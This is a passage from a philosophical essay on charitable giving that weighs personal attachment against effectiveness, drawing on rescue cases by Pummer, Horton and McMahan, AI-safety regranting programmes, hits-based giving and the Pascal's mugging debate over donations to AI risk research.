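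Scheffler did not put a number on M, but suppose a donor values her own life at $10 million, the figure that American safety agencies use. Then $1,000 is worth a ten-thousandth of her life to her. The same $1,000 would save 0.18 lives if it bought nets at $5,500 per life, so she may keep it only if M is at least about 1,800. At the estimated $125 per life for AI risk research, $1,000 saves eight people and M must be at least 80,000. On the smallest of Greaves and MacAskill's three futures, M must be at least 10 million, and with a large enough estimate she must give the money away, whatever the value of M.

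Now suppose she has decided to give the $1,000 away, and that sending it to nets instead of the choir would disappoint her about as much as losing $200. Choosing the choir still means saving 0.18 fewer lives. But she gives up the $1,000 either way, so her only personal loss from choosing nets is the disappointment, and M has to be at least about 9,100 for the choir to be allowed. If M is 5,000, she may keep the money but may not give it to the choir.

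### Two children and one pair of arms

Many people find that result absurd because they assume that anyone who is allowed to keep a sum of money is also allowed to give it to whichever charity she likes. The philosopher Theron Pummer discusses this assumption in *Whether and Where to Give* (2016). He had raised it with at least 300 people and estimated that about half found it plausible.

Pummer argues against it with a case about two runaway trains. One stranger is stuck on track A and a hundred on track B. A bystander can stop either train, but not both, by laying an arm on the track and losing it. Pummer assumes that nobody has to give up an arm for strangers, so the bystander may walk away. But if he is going to lose the arm, it seems wrong to lose it on track A, because he could save 99 more people on track B with the same sacrifice.

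The philosopher Joe Horton published a case in 2017 that shows how awkward this position is. Pummer restates it in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing* (2019). Two children face death. A passer-by can do nothing, or she can sacrifice her arms to save either one child or both. Two claims about her seem right, and together they seem to lead to a third.

1. She may do nothing, because losing both arms is too much to ask.
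2. It would be wrong to save only one child, because saving the other would cost her nothing more.
3. So if she isn't going to save both, she ought to save neither.

The third claim is hard to accept. Horton imagines a rescuer who dislikes one of the children and will save only the other, and surely nobody should talk her out of saving that one. Applied to donors, the claim would imply that a woman who refuses to buy nets ought to spend the $1,000 on a television rather than give it to the choir.

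Gordon-Solmon (2020) explains the first two claims in terms of a prerogative. The rescuer has a prerogative to keep her arms, but it protects no other interest of hers. Once she gives up her arms, she has no excuse for leaving a child behind. This explains why saving only one child seems wrong, but it does not yet deal with the third claim.

Horton answers that the rescuer's willingness changes what she may do. Someone who would not give up her arms for anyone may refuse. Someone who is willing to give them up for one child can no longer use their loss as a reason not to save both, so she ought to save both, and if she won't, she ought at least to save one. By the same reasoning, a donor who is willing to give $1,000 to the choir would be obliged to give it to a much better charity instead, unless she had an adequate personal reason to prefer the choir.

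Pummer sees two difficulties. First, if willingness creates a duty, nobody who makes a sacrifice for others ever does more than duty requires, because anyone who makes the sacrifice was willing to. Second, suppose two people both keep their arms. One was willing to lose them but in the end was too attached to them, and the other never considered losing them. On Horton's view, only the first acted wrongly, even though the second was more selfish.

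McMahan (2018), in *Doing Good and Doing the Best*, looks instead at the order of events. If the rescuer can save the children one after the other, and loses her arms while saving the first, she does nothing wrong by saving the first. Saving the second becomes her duty only then, because it requires no further sacrifice. This reasoning works less well if a single act must save either one child or both. For such cases, McMahan suggests that saving only one may be wrong and yet not impermissible, though he isn't confident that the idea is coherent. He is sure that the third claim is false. If a racist is willing to suffer a great loss to save a white stranger but refuses to save a black one as well at no further loss, McMahan can't believe that morality tells the racist to let both die.

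Pummer later rejects the step from the first two claims to the third. He imagines a rescuer who can press one of two buttons. The first saves a hundred children. The second saves the same hundred and also prevents another child from losing a foot. Either button drops the rescuer into a pit of red-hot coals. She may refuse to press either, and pressing the first is wrong because she could have saved the foot as well. But it would be ridiculous to tell her that, since she won't save the foot, she should let a hundred children die. Pummer concludes that an act can be wrong and still be permissible for someone who has ruled out the best option. A donor who won't consider nets may therefore give to the choir or keep her money for a television, but she can still be criticized for not choosing the nets.

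### How far a loved cause resembles the rescue

Whether a gift to a loved cause is open to this criticism depends on how similar it is to saving one child. McMahan thinks it is quite different. His example is Leona Helmsley, an American hotel owner with an estate of $3 billion to $8 billion. She left most of it to a trust whose first purpose was the care of dogs, after deleting a clause about medical care for the poor. McMahan doubts that most of this money was morally hers to give away, but he considers what she could do with the part that was.

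A rescuer who saves both children does everything she would have done by saving one, and more. But if Helmsley had left her money to people instead of dogs, the dogs would have been worse off. Because she cared about dogs, helping people instead would also have been a sacrifice for her, one that the rescuer doesn't make by saving the second child. Donors also choose a charity before they part with their money. McMahan shows why this matters with a case from Shelly Kagan, in which someone enters a burning building, finds a child and a caged bird, and carries out the bird. That is plainly wrong, because the rescuer has already taken the risk and could save the child without further sacrifice. But suppose the child is near one door, the bird is near another, and there is time to use only one. The rescuer then chooses before taking the risk, as a donor chooses before giving, and McMahan can't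 find a reason why choosing the bird is forbidden.

He dislikes this conclusion and notes that the same reasoning leads to worse ones. If someone could rescue a stranger from an attacker in two ways that require the same sacrifice, and one would needlessly injure the attacker, the reasoning would seem to permit that one too. Pummer's train example also counts against the reasoning, because the bystander chooses a track before losing his arm, and it still seems wrong to save one person instead of a hundred.

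A donor who loves her cause gives up more by donating elsewhere, and Pummer thinks this is a better defence, but a limited one. Suppose the bystander would lose an arm whether he saved the one or the hundred, and would also get a mild sore throat if he saved the hundred. Saving the one still seems wrong. Pummer suspects that even a moderate setback to someone's projects does not excuse a much worse choice, though he is less sure when her well-being would suffer. A donor who would simply rather support the choir is in much the same position as the bystander avoiding a sore throat. A woman whose friendships and happiness have depended on the choir since childhood may have a stronger excuse. But she can divide her money, so Pummer thinks her attachment might permit her to give part of it to the choir, but not all.

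Giving to AI risk research out of sentiment is easier to justify than giving to the choir. Pummer accepts that there may be no single best charity, only a top group whose members nobody can rank. Even after a sceptical donor discounts the estimates, AI risk research may save more lives per dollar than bed nets, or it may save fewer. If she can't tell which, she isn't knowingly refusing to do much more good whichever she chooses, so she can choose out of fear or fascination. This is probably the best defence of a sentimental gift to AI risk research, but it depends on a calculation that has already placed the research close to the top.

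Love for a cause also rarely settles which charity to support. Pummer thinks a donor who cares equally about every charity that fights blindness is wrong to pick one that does far less good than another, because her feelings give her no reason to. Someone moved by fear of AI likewise has no reason to prefer a weak research group to a strong one. Cotra met this standard. Her feelings led her to choose animals over AI, but she chose the campaign because advisers she trusted thought it was perhaps 30 to 50 percent more cost-effective than the next best opportunity to help farmed animals.

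Other philosophers doubt that Pummer's duty applies to many gifts. Berkey (2020), in *Effectiveness and Demandingness*, argues that it is quite rare for a donor to be free to keep her money but obliged to give effectively if she gives at all. He concludes that effective altruists have to defend the harder claim that well-off people must give substantial amounts. Sinclair (2018), in *Are we conditionally obligated to be effective altruists?*, objects to the assumption that people need an excuse for not doing the most good. If morality consists mainly of duties to meet people's claims, a donor who has met those claims needs no excuse for supporting the choir.

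Pummer has since argued in *The Rules of Rescue* that many people must devote at least 10 percent of their money and time to helping others, and that those who do only this minimum must spend it where it helps most. Someone who earns $50,000 would owe $5,000 to the most effective causes. After giving that, they could much more easily defend giving another $1,000 to the choir. Cotra, who pledged 10 percent of her income when she was twenty, is fairly sure she has given more than that over the years, although she hasn't kept careful records.

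### Fear for one's own life

Dickens's remark about his own death suggests a different justification. A donor who expects AI to kill her might see a gift to AI risk research as a way to protect herself. But her $1,000 buys very little protection on the assumptions behind the $125 figure.

- Reduction in her risk from $1 billion of research: 1 in 1,000
- Reduction from her $1,000: 1 in 1,000,000,000
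- Value to her, if her life is worth $10 million: 1 cent

For the gift to pay for itself, she would have to value her own life at $1 trillion. More optimistic assumptions still leave the benefit far below the cost. If she expects a good outcome to give her a thousand more years instead of fifty, and values each year equally, the benefit is 20 cents. With Salamon's figure of eight lives per dollar, it would be about $11. If she values the lives of a partner and two children as much as her own, the benefit rises from one cent to four. For it to reach $1,000, she would have to care that much about 100,000 people, and her motive would then no longer be self-interest.

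The gift is worth so little to her because everyone else gets the same benefit. At one cent for each of 8 billion people, the total benefit is $80 million. If all 340 million Americans shared the cost of the $1 billion programme, each would pay about $3 for protection worth $10,000. Self-interest is therefore a good reason to vote for a tax that funds AI risk research, but a bad reason to donate alone, since other people's money would give her almost all of the protection anyway. If she wants to improve her own chance of survival, a medical test that lowered her risk of death by one in 10,000 would be worth the full $1,000 to her and would protect her 100,000 times as well as the gift.

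Fear may prompt a donor to give, but the eight lives her gift would save in expectation still justify it. Fear is a poor guide to how much to give, though. Dickens's fear grew while his estimate of the danger stayed about the same, so his fear must have been out of proportion either before or after it grew. It may well have been too weak before, since he had accepted the arguments for years and that hadn't been enough to make him donate.

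### What keeps a donor giving

Another practical reason to follow one's feelings is that people who give without them tend to stop. Cotra's history fits this. When she took her pledge, she expected to work as a trader or software engineer and to find giving a welcome change from an ordinary job. But she joined Open Philanthropy, where she influenced far larger sums than she could ever give and came home exhausted. Adding $15,000 of her own to a $2.4 million grant she had just deliberated over didn't excite her. For several years she put her donations into a donor lottery, in which people pool their money and the winner decides where it all goes, and she was thankful to lose. The campaign against the Save Our Bacon Act was the first thing in a long while that had moved her to give, and she hoped to hold on to the feeling.

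Such a feeling could be worth the money spent on it. For example, one donor gives $1,000 a year to the charity with the highest expected value and stops after five years, for a total of $5,000. Another gives that charity $800 a year and spends $200 a year on causes she loves. Her total to the charity passes the first donor's in the seventh year, and if she continues for twenty years it reaches $16,000. The $200 a year is then a good investment even for someone who cares only about expected value.

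The example assumes that she keeps giving because of the $200, but there is little evidence for that. A commenter on LessWrong's *Care and demandingness* warns that heavy moral demands alienate or exhaust people, who may then reject the whole ideology instead of settling for a more moderate version. This is believable, but it is one person's impression. Cotra's giving had faded for several reasons, including tiredness and the belief that the groups she knew best already had enough money, so a more moving cause might not have prevented it. The argument also doesn't apply to a donor who would have kept giving anyway.

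The defence is also weaker for AI risk research than for most other causes. If superintelligent AI arrives within five years, which Cotra thinks may well happen, the donor who lasts twenty years will have given AI risk research only $4,000 by then, compared with $5,000 from the donor who burns out. But Cotra's sense that time was short contributed to her gift to the animals, because she worried that she and her husband would die before they had done any good with the money.

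### Sympathy for the near and the familiar

The main objection to giving by feeling is that people feel most for what they know. Pummer repeats a common example in which $40,000 can either train one guide dog for a blind American or pay for surgery that reverses the effects of trachoma, an eye infection, for 2,000 people in Africa. Donors in rich countries are much more likely to know someone with a guide dog than someone with trachoma. They are also much more likely to have lost a relative to cancer or Parkinson's disease than to tuberculosis, which kills over a million people a year. A donor who gives to fight the illness that killed a relative is honouring someone she loved, but if everyone did the same, most of the money would go to illnesses that affect people with rich relatives.

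This objection rests on the fact that people's attachments depend on the lives they have led, so it doesn't rely on the disputed experiments about single victims. AI risk research suffers because most of the people it might save are strangers to the donor, and many are not yet born. Within the field, however, attachment can direct money to people the donor already knows. Cotra's friends ran many of the organisations she might have supported, and giving money to slightly raise a friend's salary struck her as self-dealing.

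Sympathy isn't always so narrow. Cotra wept over billions of animals she would never see. She writes that she rarely looks at that part of the world these days, but she was moved when she did. A view Thomas Sinclair develops in *Effective Altruism and Requiring Reasons to Help Others* (2024) would give this moral weight. He argues that walking past a drowning child is so clearly wrong because the passer-by has taken in the child's plight and fails to respond to it.

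Sinclair thinks distance makes little difference to whether we have to help someone. If a man in New York dials a wrong number and hears a stranger in Massachusetts collapse, he has to call an ambulance. But a cyclist who doesn't notice a small child a few feet away slipping towards a river does not commit the same wrong as someone who notices and does nothing. Sinclair thinks most people who fail to give are more like the cyclist, so failing to give isn't usually like leaving a child to drown. On this view, Cotra, having taken in what happens to the animals, would have had a reason to help them that someone who had never thought about them lacked. A person who has spent years absorbed in the danger from AI might have a similar reason to fund research on it.

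But, as Sinclair recognises, failing to take in someone's plight can itself be wrong. Otherwise a donor could reduce what she owes to people with tuberculosis by never reading about them. And a donor who lets her feelings decide will help whichever group she happened to read about first.

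## Treating personal interest as a source of knowledge

A donor who has spent years on a subject may be excited by a project because she has noticed something in it that other people would miss. Her excitement is then evidence that the project is good, so it helps to justify her donation as well as explain it. On this view, following her feelings can do more good than ignoring them, whereas a personal prerogative merely permits her to follow them even if other people are worse off as a result.

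Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who used to work at OpenAI, reasons in this way in *My 2025 donations (so far)* (2025). After selling some of his OpenAI shares for the first time, he directed about $460,000 in donations, including $100,000 from Manifund. He gave more than ten times as much of his own money as in any earlier year.

| Recipient | Amount | Ngo's later view |
|---|---|---|
| Lightcone, which runs LessWrong and a conference venue | $100,000 | still excited, slightly more sceptical of conferences |
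| Apart Research, which runs AI safety hackathons | $100,000 | would give perhaps half |
| Sahil, a researcher with an ambitious vision for AI | $100,000 | a bet on Ngo's own research taste |
| Alignment of Complex Systems research group | $50,000 | a bet on his taste |
| Janus, who experiments with AI models | $50,000 | a bet on his taste |
| A public debate in London on whether AI progress will explode | about $25,000 | would not fund |
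| Conferences on the theory of agents | $20,000 | still excited |
| Palladium, a magazine about governance and politics | $15,000 | too far from his interests to fund on a large scale |

Ngo saw himself as giving "on behalf of the AI safety community", and he paid for Apart and the debate because he thought the community as a whole should fund them. He now thinks this was the wrong way for him to choose. He controls very little of the community's money and has unusual views that took him a long time to develop, so he wants to back things he is unusually excited about. He has also lost faith in public outreach. He has second thoughts about Apart and the debate, and not funding them would free about $75,000, a sixth of the total.

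He then decided that the best way to bet on his research taste was to hire research assistants for himself, which could use up most of his donation budget for the following year. He might have found a funder, but he didn't want to depend on one, at least at first. He hopes other people who got rich at AI companies will do the same, because he thinks institutions rarely reward very original research.

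In the comments, Ngo attributed the change to no longer suspecting that the people who were right early about AI were just lucky. He now believes that some people are much better than others, and that the best thinkers on the subject are still mostly those who were there at the start. If that is true, recruiting many people and hoping that something good comes of it is a poor use of money.

Ngo doesn't encourage people with less than a few million dollars to donate, so he isn't offering a rule for a donor with $1,000. She might still want to know whether his reasoning applies to her.

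### Four premises

Ngo doesn't set the argument out formally, but it needs something like these premises:

1. A small donor controls very little of the field's money.
2. The large funders share similar views, so they tend to miss the same projects.
3. Someone with unusual knowledge can find some of the projects they miss.
4. Her excitement tracks that knowledge, so good projects excite her more than bad ones.

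If all four are true, she will usually do more good by funding what excites her than by copying the large funders.

Ngo's $460,000 was less than a thousandth of the roughly $570 million that Manifund estimates the field received in 2025. Someone giving that little doesn't need to spread their money the way the whole field should, because the large funders will hardly notice what they do.

The second is partly true. Manifund estimates that Coefficient Giving supplied around 70 percent of the money in 2025 and will supply over half in 2026, so anything its staff overlook may well go unfunded. But a project can also lack money because several competent people considered it and rejected it. Neel Nanda, a researcher who directs some of Manifund's money, seems to have had this in mind when he gave $60,000 to a fellowship for bloggers who write about AI. He explains in Manifund's *Where regrantors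 give* that the fellowship fell into a gap between existing funders, so its lack of money didn't indicate a hidden flaw. Other gaps are already well known. Several people who gave to Lightcone through Manifund mentioned that it has trouble getting money from the usual sources, so funding it takes some independence but no special insight.

### Budgets for people who know the field

Regranting programmes put the third premise into practice by giving informed people a budget and letting them choose the grants. Manifund has run one for AI safety since 2023, in which 22 regrantors have made 331 grants totalling $5.1 million.

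In 2023, for example, four regrantors gave $143,200 to the founders of Timaeus, a research group that studies how structure forms inside a neural network during training. It was their first research funding. *What makes a good "regrant"?* (Richardson, 2025) explains that the main backer, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, had mentored one of the founders and so knew things about him that other donors didn't. Richardson, who works for Manifund, thinks the group would probably have found money elsewhere, but months later.

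A smaller grant also drew on this kind of knowledge. Robert Long, an expert on whether AI could be conscious, had ideas for experiments but wasn't sure whether to ask the AI companies for help. Joel Becker, a regrantor who knew this, paid $7,200 for five weeks of Long's time so that Long could work on these ideas instead of job applications. Long later founded Eleos AI, which has since raised more than $2 million.

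In both cases the regrantor knew something useful about a person, but it is less clear that either case required unusual taste. Austin Chen of Manifund remembers regrantors hesitating over Timaeus because everyone thought it was obviously good and nobody knew whose budget the money should come from. In the 2025 round, more than half of the $2 million went to projects that at least two regrantors supported. Ngo's two later regrants, of $15,000 and $5,000, went to projects that no other regrantor funded, which fits his new policy.

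A much larger trial supports the same conclusion. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, which Nick Beckstead ran, gave more than 100 people budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars to regrant. By mid-June they had made 168 grants worth about $31 million, 60 of them for AI, although more than half of the regrantors had made none. In Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues' *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (2022), the staff reported that they wouldn't otherwise have known about most of these opportunities, which seemed about as good as the fund's other grants. But they would probably have been happy to make around 80 percent of the grants, by value, without deferring to the regrantor. So the regrantors helped mostly by finding projects, and the staff had to trust the regrantors' judgement over their own for only about a fifth of the money. The staff planned to review the results that autumn.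 The fund shut down in November, when FTX collapsed, according to EA Forum's *Future Fund*.

Manifund has had longer to see results. Its fundraising appeal, *Regranting in 2026* (2026), describes six successes and argues that a few of these can prove the programme's value because they can outweigh many failures. That is true if the successes are big enough, but 331 projects chosen at random would also have a best six.

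Manifund did try to measure the return on its best grant. Timaeus merged in 2026 into Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) credits Timaeus with 20 percent of that sum, or $32 million, and divides it by the $600,000 that Timaeus raised in 2023. The result is a 53-fold return, which would make the regrantors' $143,000 worth $7.6 million, more than the programme's whole budget so far.

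This treats Timaeus like a start-up, but a start-up's first investors own a smaller share after each later funding round. If Timaeus had sold a fifth of itself every year, the three rounds since 2023 would have cut the return to about 27 times and the stake to $3.9 million, which is less than the $5.2 million budget.

A more basic problem is that the money a project later raises doesn't measure how much it reduces risk. A regrantor scores well on this measure by guessing what Coefficient will like. If she finds an excellent project that Coefficient never appreciates, she scores nothing, even though, according to the argument, she is good at finding such projects. The Future Fund had a similar problem because it paid regrantors partly according to whether its staff later funded the projects the regrantors had started.

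### Excitement with someone to question it

In 2016 Karnofsky gave the best-known defence of grants that will probably fail, which he called hits-based giving. He said that Open Philanthropy would fund work with more than a 90 percent chance of failure if the expected value was high enough. A single success on the scale of the Green Revolution, which the Rockefeller Foundation's crop research helped bring about, would outweigh many failures.

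Karnofsky thought the best ideas often start without strong evidence or agreement among experts, so he didn't ask for either. His ideal grant was one that a trusted staff member with deep knowledge of the subject was very excited to make to someone whose approach few others valued. So he too treated excitement as evidence, but he wanted it to come from someone who had studied the field, its people and its other funders. He also questioned that person about what could go wrong before approving the grant.

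Ngo has the knowledge, but he has to question himself. Hiring his own assistants removes another check, since he will also judge the research he pays for. Richardson raised a related doubt about Dan Hendrycks, a regrantor who put $250,000 into a publication launched by the organisation he directs. A donor who admires Hendrycks's own work can fund it directly, so she has reason to give him a regranting budget only if she values his judgement of other people's work. Hendrycks objected that the publication was only weeks old and that an earlier grant of his, for a test of hazardous knowledge in AI models, was a fairer example.

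Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, looked into how 23 speculative grants had turned out at least two years after they were made. The grants came from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports many small and untried projects.

| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Better than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As good as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as good as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
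| Unsuccessful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Too little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 did at least as well as expected, though Sempere more cautiously put the success rate at 30 to 40 percent. He found this disappointing at first but thought it might show that the fund was taking about the right amount of risk. He relied mainly on quick web searches, and some people who seemed to have produced nothing had unpublished work. His ratings also measure output, not changes in the danger from AI. One grant of $39,000 went to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment. His average views rose from about 20,000 to 107,000, but Sempere couldn't tell whether the videos had led anyone to become a researcher or a donor.

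His most useful finding for a donor is that people who had already done the kind of work they were proposing seemed to do significantly better. Anyone can check for that experience without being excited, so excitement is a source of knowledge only if it improves on what a donor could learn from a CV.

### When excitement carries information

Suppose one AI safety project in ten is very good. A donor gets excited about 60 percent of the very good ones and 20 percent of the others. A quarter of the projects that excite her will then be very good, two and a half times the share she would get by choosing at random. Another donor feels just as sure about his picks but gets excited about 60 percent of both kinds. Only a tenth of the projects that excite him will be very good, the same as if he chose at random.

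Ngo may resemble the first donor, because he has worked in the field for years and long conversations can reveal qualities in a researcher that an application doesn't. But people also enjoy talking to those who think like them. If Ngo finds his discussions with Sahil productive because they share assumptions, his excitement is evidence that they think alike, and the research could still be mistaken. He admits he is confused about how likely Sahil's plans are to succeed. People normally develop good judgement by seeing many results, but in this field the most important results may arrive too late for anyone to learn from them.

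Even the first donor, who is good at telling strong AI projects from weak ones, can't use her excitement to decide whether AI risk research does more good than mosquito nets. If AI fascinates her and malaria doesn't, the AI projects will excite her more even if nets are the better use of money. Ngo avoids this mistake by using his taste only to choose among projects related to his own field.

### The computing enthusiasts

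The journalist Dylan Matthews accused effective altruists of this mistake after attending an effective altruism conference at Google in the summer of 2015, where much of the talk was about AI. The NextBillion excerpt of his article, *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015), explains that effective altruists believed charity had often failed because donors wanted to feel good. But Matthews wrote that "the computer science majors have convinced each other" that computer science research was the best way to save the world, and he blamed the narrow mix of people in the movement.

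*A response to Matthews on AI Risk* replied that critics call people who worry about AI ignorant if they aren't computer scientists and self-serving if they are. Several of these people had also changed course. Yudkowsky had wanted to build AI before he turned to making it safe, Bostrom had started as a philosopher, and the AI professor Stuart Russell came to take the danger seriously while on sabbatical. A commenter added that many people had moved into computing because of the risk, and that one could also accuse supporters of animal or poverty charities of self-interest, since they too often began with those causes.

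These replies show that an interest in computing doesn't explain everyone's belief. Michael Dickens is better evidence of this than Yudkowsky, who gave up a plan but stayed with the subject he loved. Dickens found AI charities off-putting for years before he accepted that he should fund them, so his conclusion went against his tastes. Even so, the people who hear the case for AI risk research and stay to discuss it are mostly those who enjoy it, so they can agree without having tested the case very hard.

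Matthews has since changed his mind, and in *The AI people have been right a lot* (Matthews 2026) he says it is extremely obvious that he was wrong not to take the technology seriously. He had assumed that mainstream scientists, banks and insurers would be preparing if AI were a big deal, and he had distrusted anything that sounded like futurism. The people he met in 2015 included Chris Olah, who went on to co-found Anthropic, and Buck Shlegeris, then a programmer at PayPal, who founded Redwood Research. Matthews now works for Coefficient Giving and trusts this community's predictions much more. One of its members, Leopold Aschenbrenner, forecast in 2024 that investment in AI infrastructure would reach $520 billion in 2026, and Matthews expected the true figure to be $650 billion to $700 billion.

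The enthusiasts were right that AI would matter enormously, which is real evidence that their interest led them to an insight, but weaker evidence about enthusiasts in general. Matthews mentions the Extropians, an earlier group of technological optimists whose predictions often went badly wrong. A fair test would count every group that was sure its favourite technology would change the world, including those now forgotten.

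Being right about AI's importance also doesn't show that the donations did any good. The title of henryaj's *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* suggests that foresight may have made things worse, which could happen if, for instance, early warnings about powerful AI inspired people to build it sooner. Matthews's original complaint was about the best use of charitable money, and a correct forecast settles only part of that question.

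A donor can also give personal interest too little weight, as Karnofsky may have done in the years when he found AI fascinating but did not treat that as a reason to fund work on it.

### What a donor should write down

After Karnofsky's essay, the forecaster Peter Wildeford offered $1,500 for a study to answer the question in his title, *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* An individual donor can ask the same about her own giving, but she can't learn much from a few grants. Suppose that ordinary grants succeed 10 percent of the time and that hers, because of her taste, succeed 20 percent of the time. Over eight grants, the number on Ngo's list, she has an 83 percent chance of at least one success, compared with 57 percent for someone with no special taste. She would need 70 or 80 grants to tell the difference reliably.

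Manifund advises donors to look at who has had the best returns, but some regrantors will have excellent returns by luck. If 22 regrantors each make 15 grants, and each grant has a 1 percent chance of an enormous success, about three regrantors will have one even if none has any skill.

The record will be more informative if it includes projects she didn't fund. Before each decision, she could rate her excitement from one to ten, note the applicant's experience, and write down what she expects the project to produce and by when. Two years later, someone who hasn't seen the ratings could judge the results of every project. If the projects that excited her did better than others from equally experienced applicants, her excitement helps her pick good projects. Otherwise, she has been paying for her own enjoyment. She should also record why she gave. Ngo's public reason for the Apart grant was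 that hands-on experimentation is probably the best form of outreach and that Apart did it well, so he can now see that his view of outreach is mainly what changed.

Donors could learn faster by pooling their records. Manifund's regrantors already publish reasons for many of their 331 grants, and a researcher could compare the enthusiasm in those reasons with what the projects achieved. The researcher would need a measure of success other than a later grant from Coefficient, such as whether other researchers used the results. The comparison wouldn't show whether a donor overrates AI as a cause, because every project in it would be about AI. To check that, the donor could ask people who know the field but don't enjoy it whether they would still donate to it.

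## Whether such gifts are bets on tiny probabilities

A donor's $1,000 will almost certainly make no difference to whether AI causes a catastrophe, however well she chooses among projects. On the expected-value view, she may still have good reason to give it, because so many lives are at stake. Critics reply that, by the same reasoning, she should give her wallet to any stranger who promises a large enough benefit in return.

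### The mugger's offer

In his 2007 post *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky introduced a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. In this notation, 3^^3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. The next number, 3^^^3, is a tower of 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below it, and 3^^^^3 is vastly larger still. The threat is almost certainly empty, but the number takes very few symbols to write. Standard formal versions of Occam's razor make a hypothesis less probable the longer its description is, however many people it involves, so the probability shrinks far more slowly than the number of victims grows, and the expected deaths are enormous. Yudkowsky worried that an AI built to reason this way would care only about such threats. He would sooner doubt his own grasp of rationality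 than pay, but he had no rule that justified refusing.

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, presents the problem as a conversation between a mugger and Blaise Pascal, the mathematician who argued for believing in God because an eternal reward outweighs any finite loss. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he proposes a deal for Pascal's wallet. Pascal values the wallet at one happy day and puts the chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep his word at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days in return.

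1/10¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ − 1 = 99 happy days

Pascal sees no flaw in the mathematics and hands over his wallet. He would have done so even if he had thought the mugger less likely to keep his promise, because the mugger could have promised more.

AI risk charities can look like Pascal's mugger. They ask for a modest sum, tell a story that the donor can't check, and describe stakes so large that her doubts hardly seem to matter. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger is in a pub, wants a pint, and appeals to the long-term future of humanity instead of magic. Bram Cohen, the programmer who created BitTorrent, makes the comparison with AI in *Pascal's Mugging and AI Safety*. He imagines con artists who claim to be aliens in need of help. If everyone paid them, they would soon absorb most of what the world produces. Cohen says he would gladly help a real alien, but he needs some evidence first,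 because money he gives to an impostor won't be there when the real one arrives.

Even someone who maximises expected value can use Cohen's answer. If vast payoffs are possible, a man in an alley is an unlikely route to them, and the five dollars would be more likely to produce one almost anywhere else. An AI safety group must also be a better route to such payoffs than other uses of the money, but unlike the mugger, it can offer a research record for a donor to examine.

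### Three probabilities

Defenders usually reply that the danger from AI isn't a remote possibility. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* reports that people who work in AI safety, when asked how likely humanity is to go extinct within ten years, gave figures such as 10, 20 or 50 percent, and sometimes 99. None of them gave a tiny probability, such as one in a sextillion, and then appealed to the size of the future. The essay's own estimate is about 1 percent, roughly the share of Americans in prison or jail.

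Other estimates are just as scattered. Dario Amodei, who wrote up the mathematics of discounting for GiveWell, put the chance of things going very badly at 25 percent in September 2025. Dickens put the chance of catastrophe at around 50 percent that year. The survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, with its median of 5 or 10 percent, dates from 2023, before much of the progress that alarms people now. These estimates don't all cover the same event, since extinction within a decade is much narrower than things going very badly. The people who give them also aren't a random sample, since those who study the evidence may be more likely to work on preventing extinction if they expect it. A donor can't get a reliable estimate by averaging these numbers, but even 1 percent is more than a trillion times the chance that Pascal gave the mugger.

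Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, argues that this reply misses the point because what matters is the probability that the donor makes the difference. Suppose that at the end of time God will flip a coin and send everyone to heaven on heads and to hell on tails. A stranger offers to make it land heads in exchange for your wallet. The offer is a mugging even though the chance of hell is 50 percent, because the chance that your wallet changes the result is tiny.

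People who call such gifts bets on tiny probabilities conflate three different probabilities. The table lists all three for the example in which $1 billion of research lowers the risk from 10 to 9.9 percent.

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe if nobody funds the research | 1 in 10 |
| $1 billion of research averts a catastrophe | 1 in 1,000 |
| A $1,000 gift averts a catastrophe | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |

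If spending beyond that billion also helped, the whole field would have a better chance than the billion alone, so only the donor's own chance is tiny. One commenter pointed out that people often argue about what a government should do, and that a government could plausibly cut the risk a good deal. Thornley agreed that pointing to a high risk is a good enough reply in that case. That reply doesn't answer a donor who asks about her own money.

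Thornley still thinks the charge fails for individuals too. He suggests that most of his readers are at most about four acquaintances away from a president or the head of an AI company, and could influence someone who influences someone else. That may encourage someone willing to lobby. But the length of the chain is weak evidence of whether a message would get through, and a donor who only sends money still has odds of about one in a billion under the example's assumptions.

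### Votes, engines and roads

People accept odds nearly this long when they volunteer for political campaigns. In *If elections aren’t a Pascal’s mugging, existential risk shouldn’t be either*, Wiblin (2012) estimated that one volunteer has between a one in 100,000 and a one in 10 million chance of swinging an American presidential election. He guessed that a talented person who devotes a whole career to preventing a global catastrophe has a chance of success only ten or a hundred times smaller, with far more at stake. Wiblin had never heard anyone reject campaigning merely because it combines a low probability with a high payoff, though people may think a campaign isn't worth joining because the candidates are too alike or the race isn't close. He saw no point between the two cases where expected value should stop counting.

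Safety engineers routinely deal with probabilities this small. According to *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and a failure hardly ever leads to a fatal crash. Pilots still rehearse for an engine failure before every take-off. Nobody thinks they have fallen for Pascal's mugging, even though a pilot who skipped the rehearsal would almost certainly get away with it.

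The same essay estimates that crossing a British road without looking carries about an eight-in-a-million chance of injury. Someone who did it every day for fifty years would have roughly a one-in-seven chance of being hurt. Likewise, a seat belt almost never matters on any one journey. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* accepts that wearing one is sensible, but argues that this is because the habit lowers a person's overall risk, so it doesn't justify large sacrifices for a single one-in-a-million chance.

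The objection to the comparison is fair, because a donor who gives $1,000 every year for fifty years has only a one-in-20-million chance of averting a catastrophe. Her gifts add up to a noticeable chance only when combined with other people's, so she is more like a voter than a driver. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* would treat one in a million as clearly an ordinary risk and one in 10 billion as reasonably Pascalian. Each of her gifts, at one in a billion, falls in the disputed range between them.

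### Fifty thousand good trades

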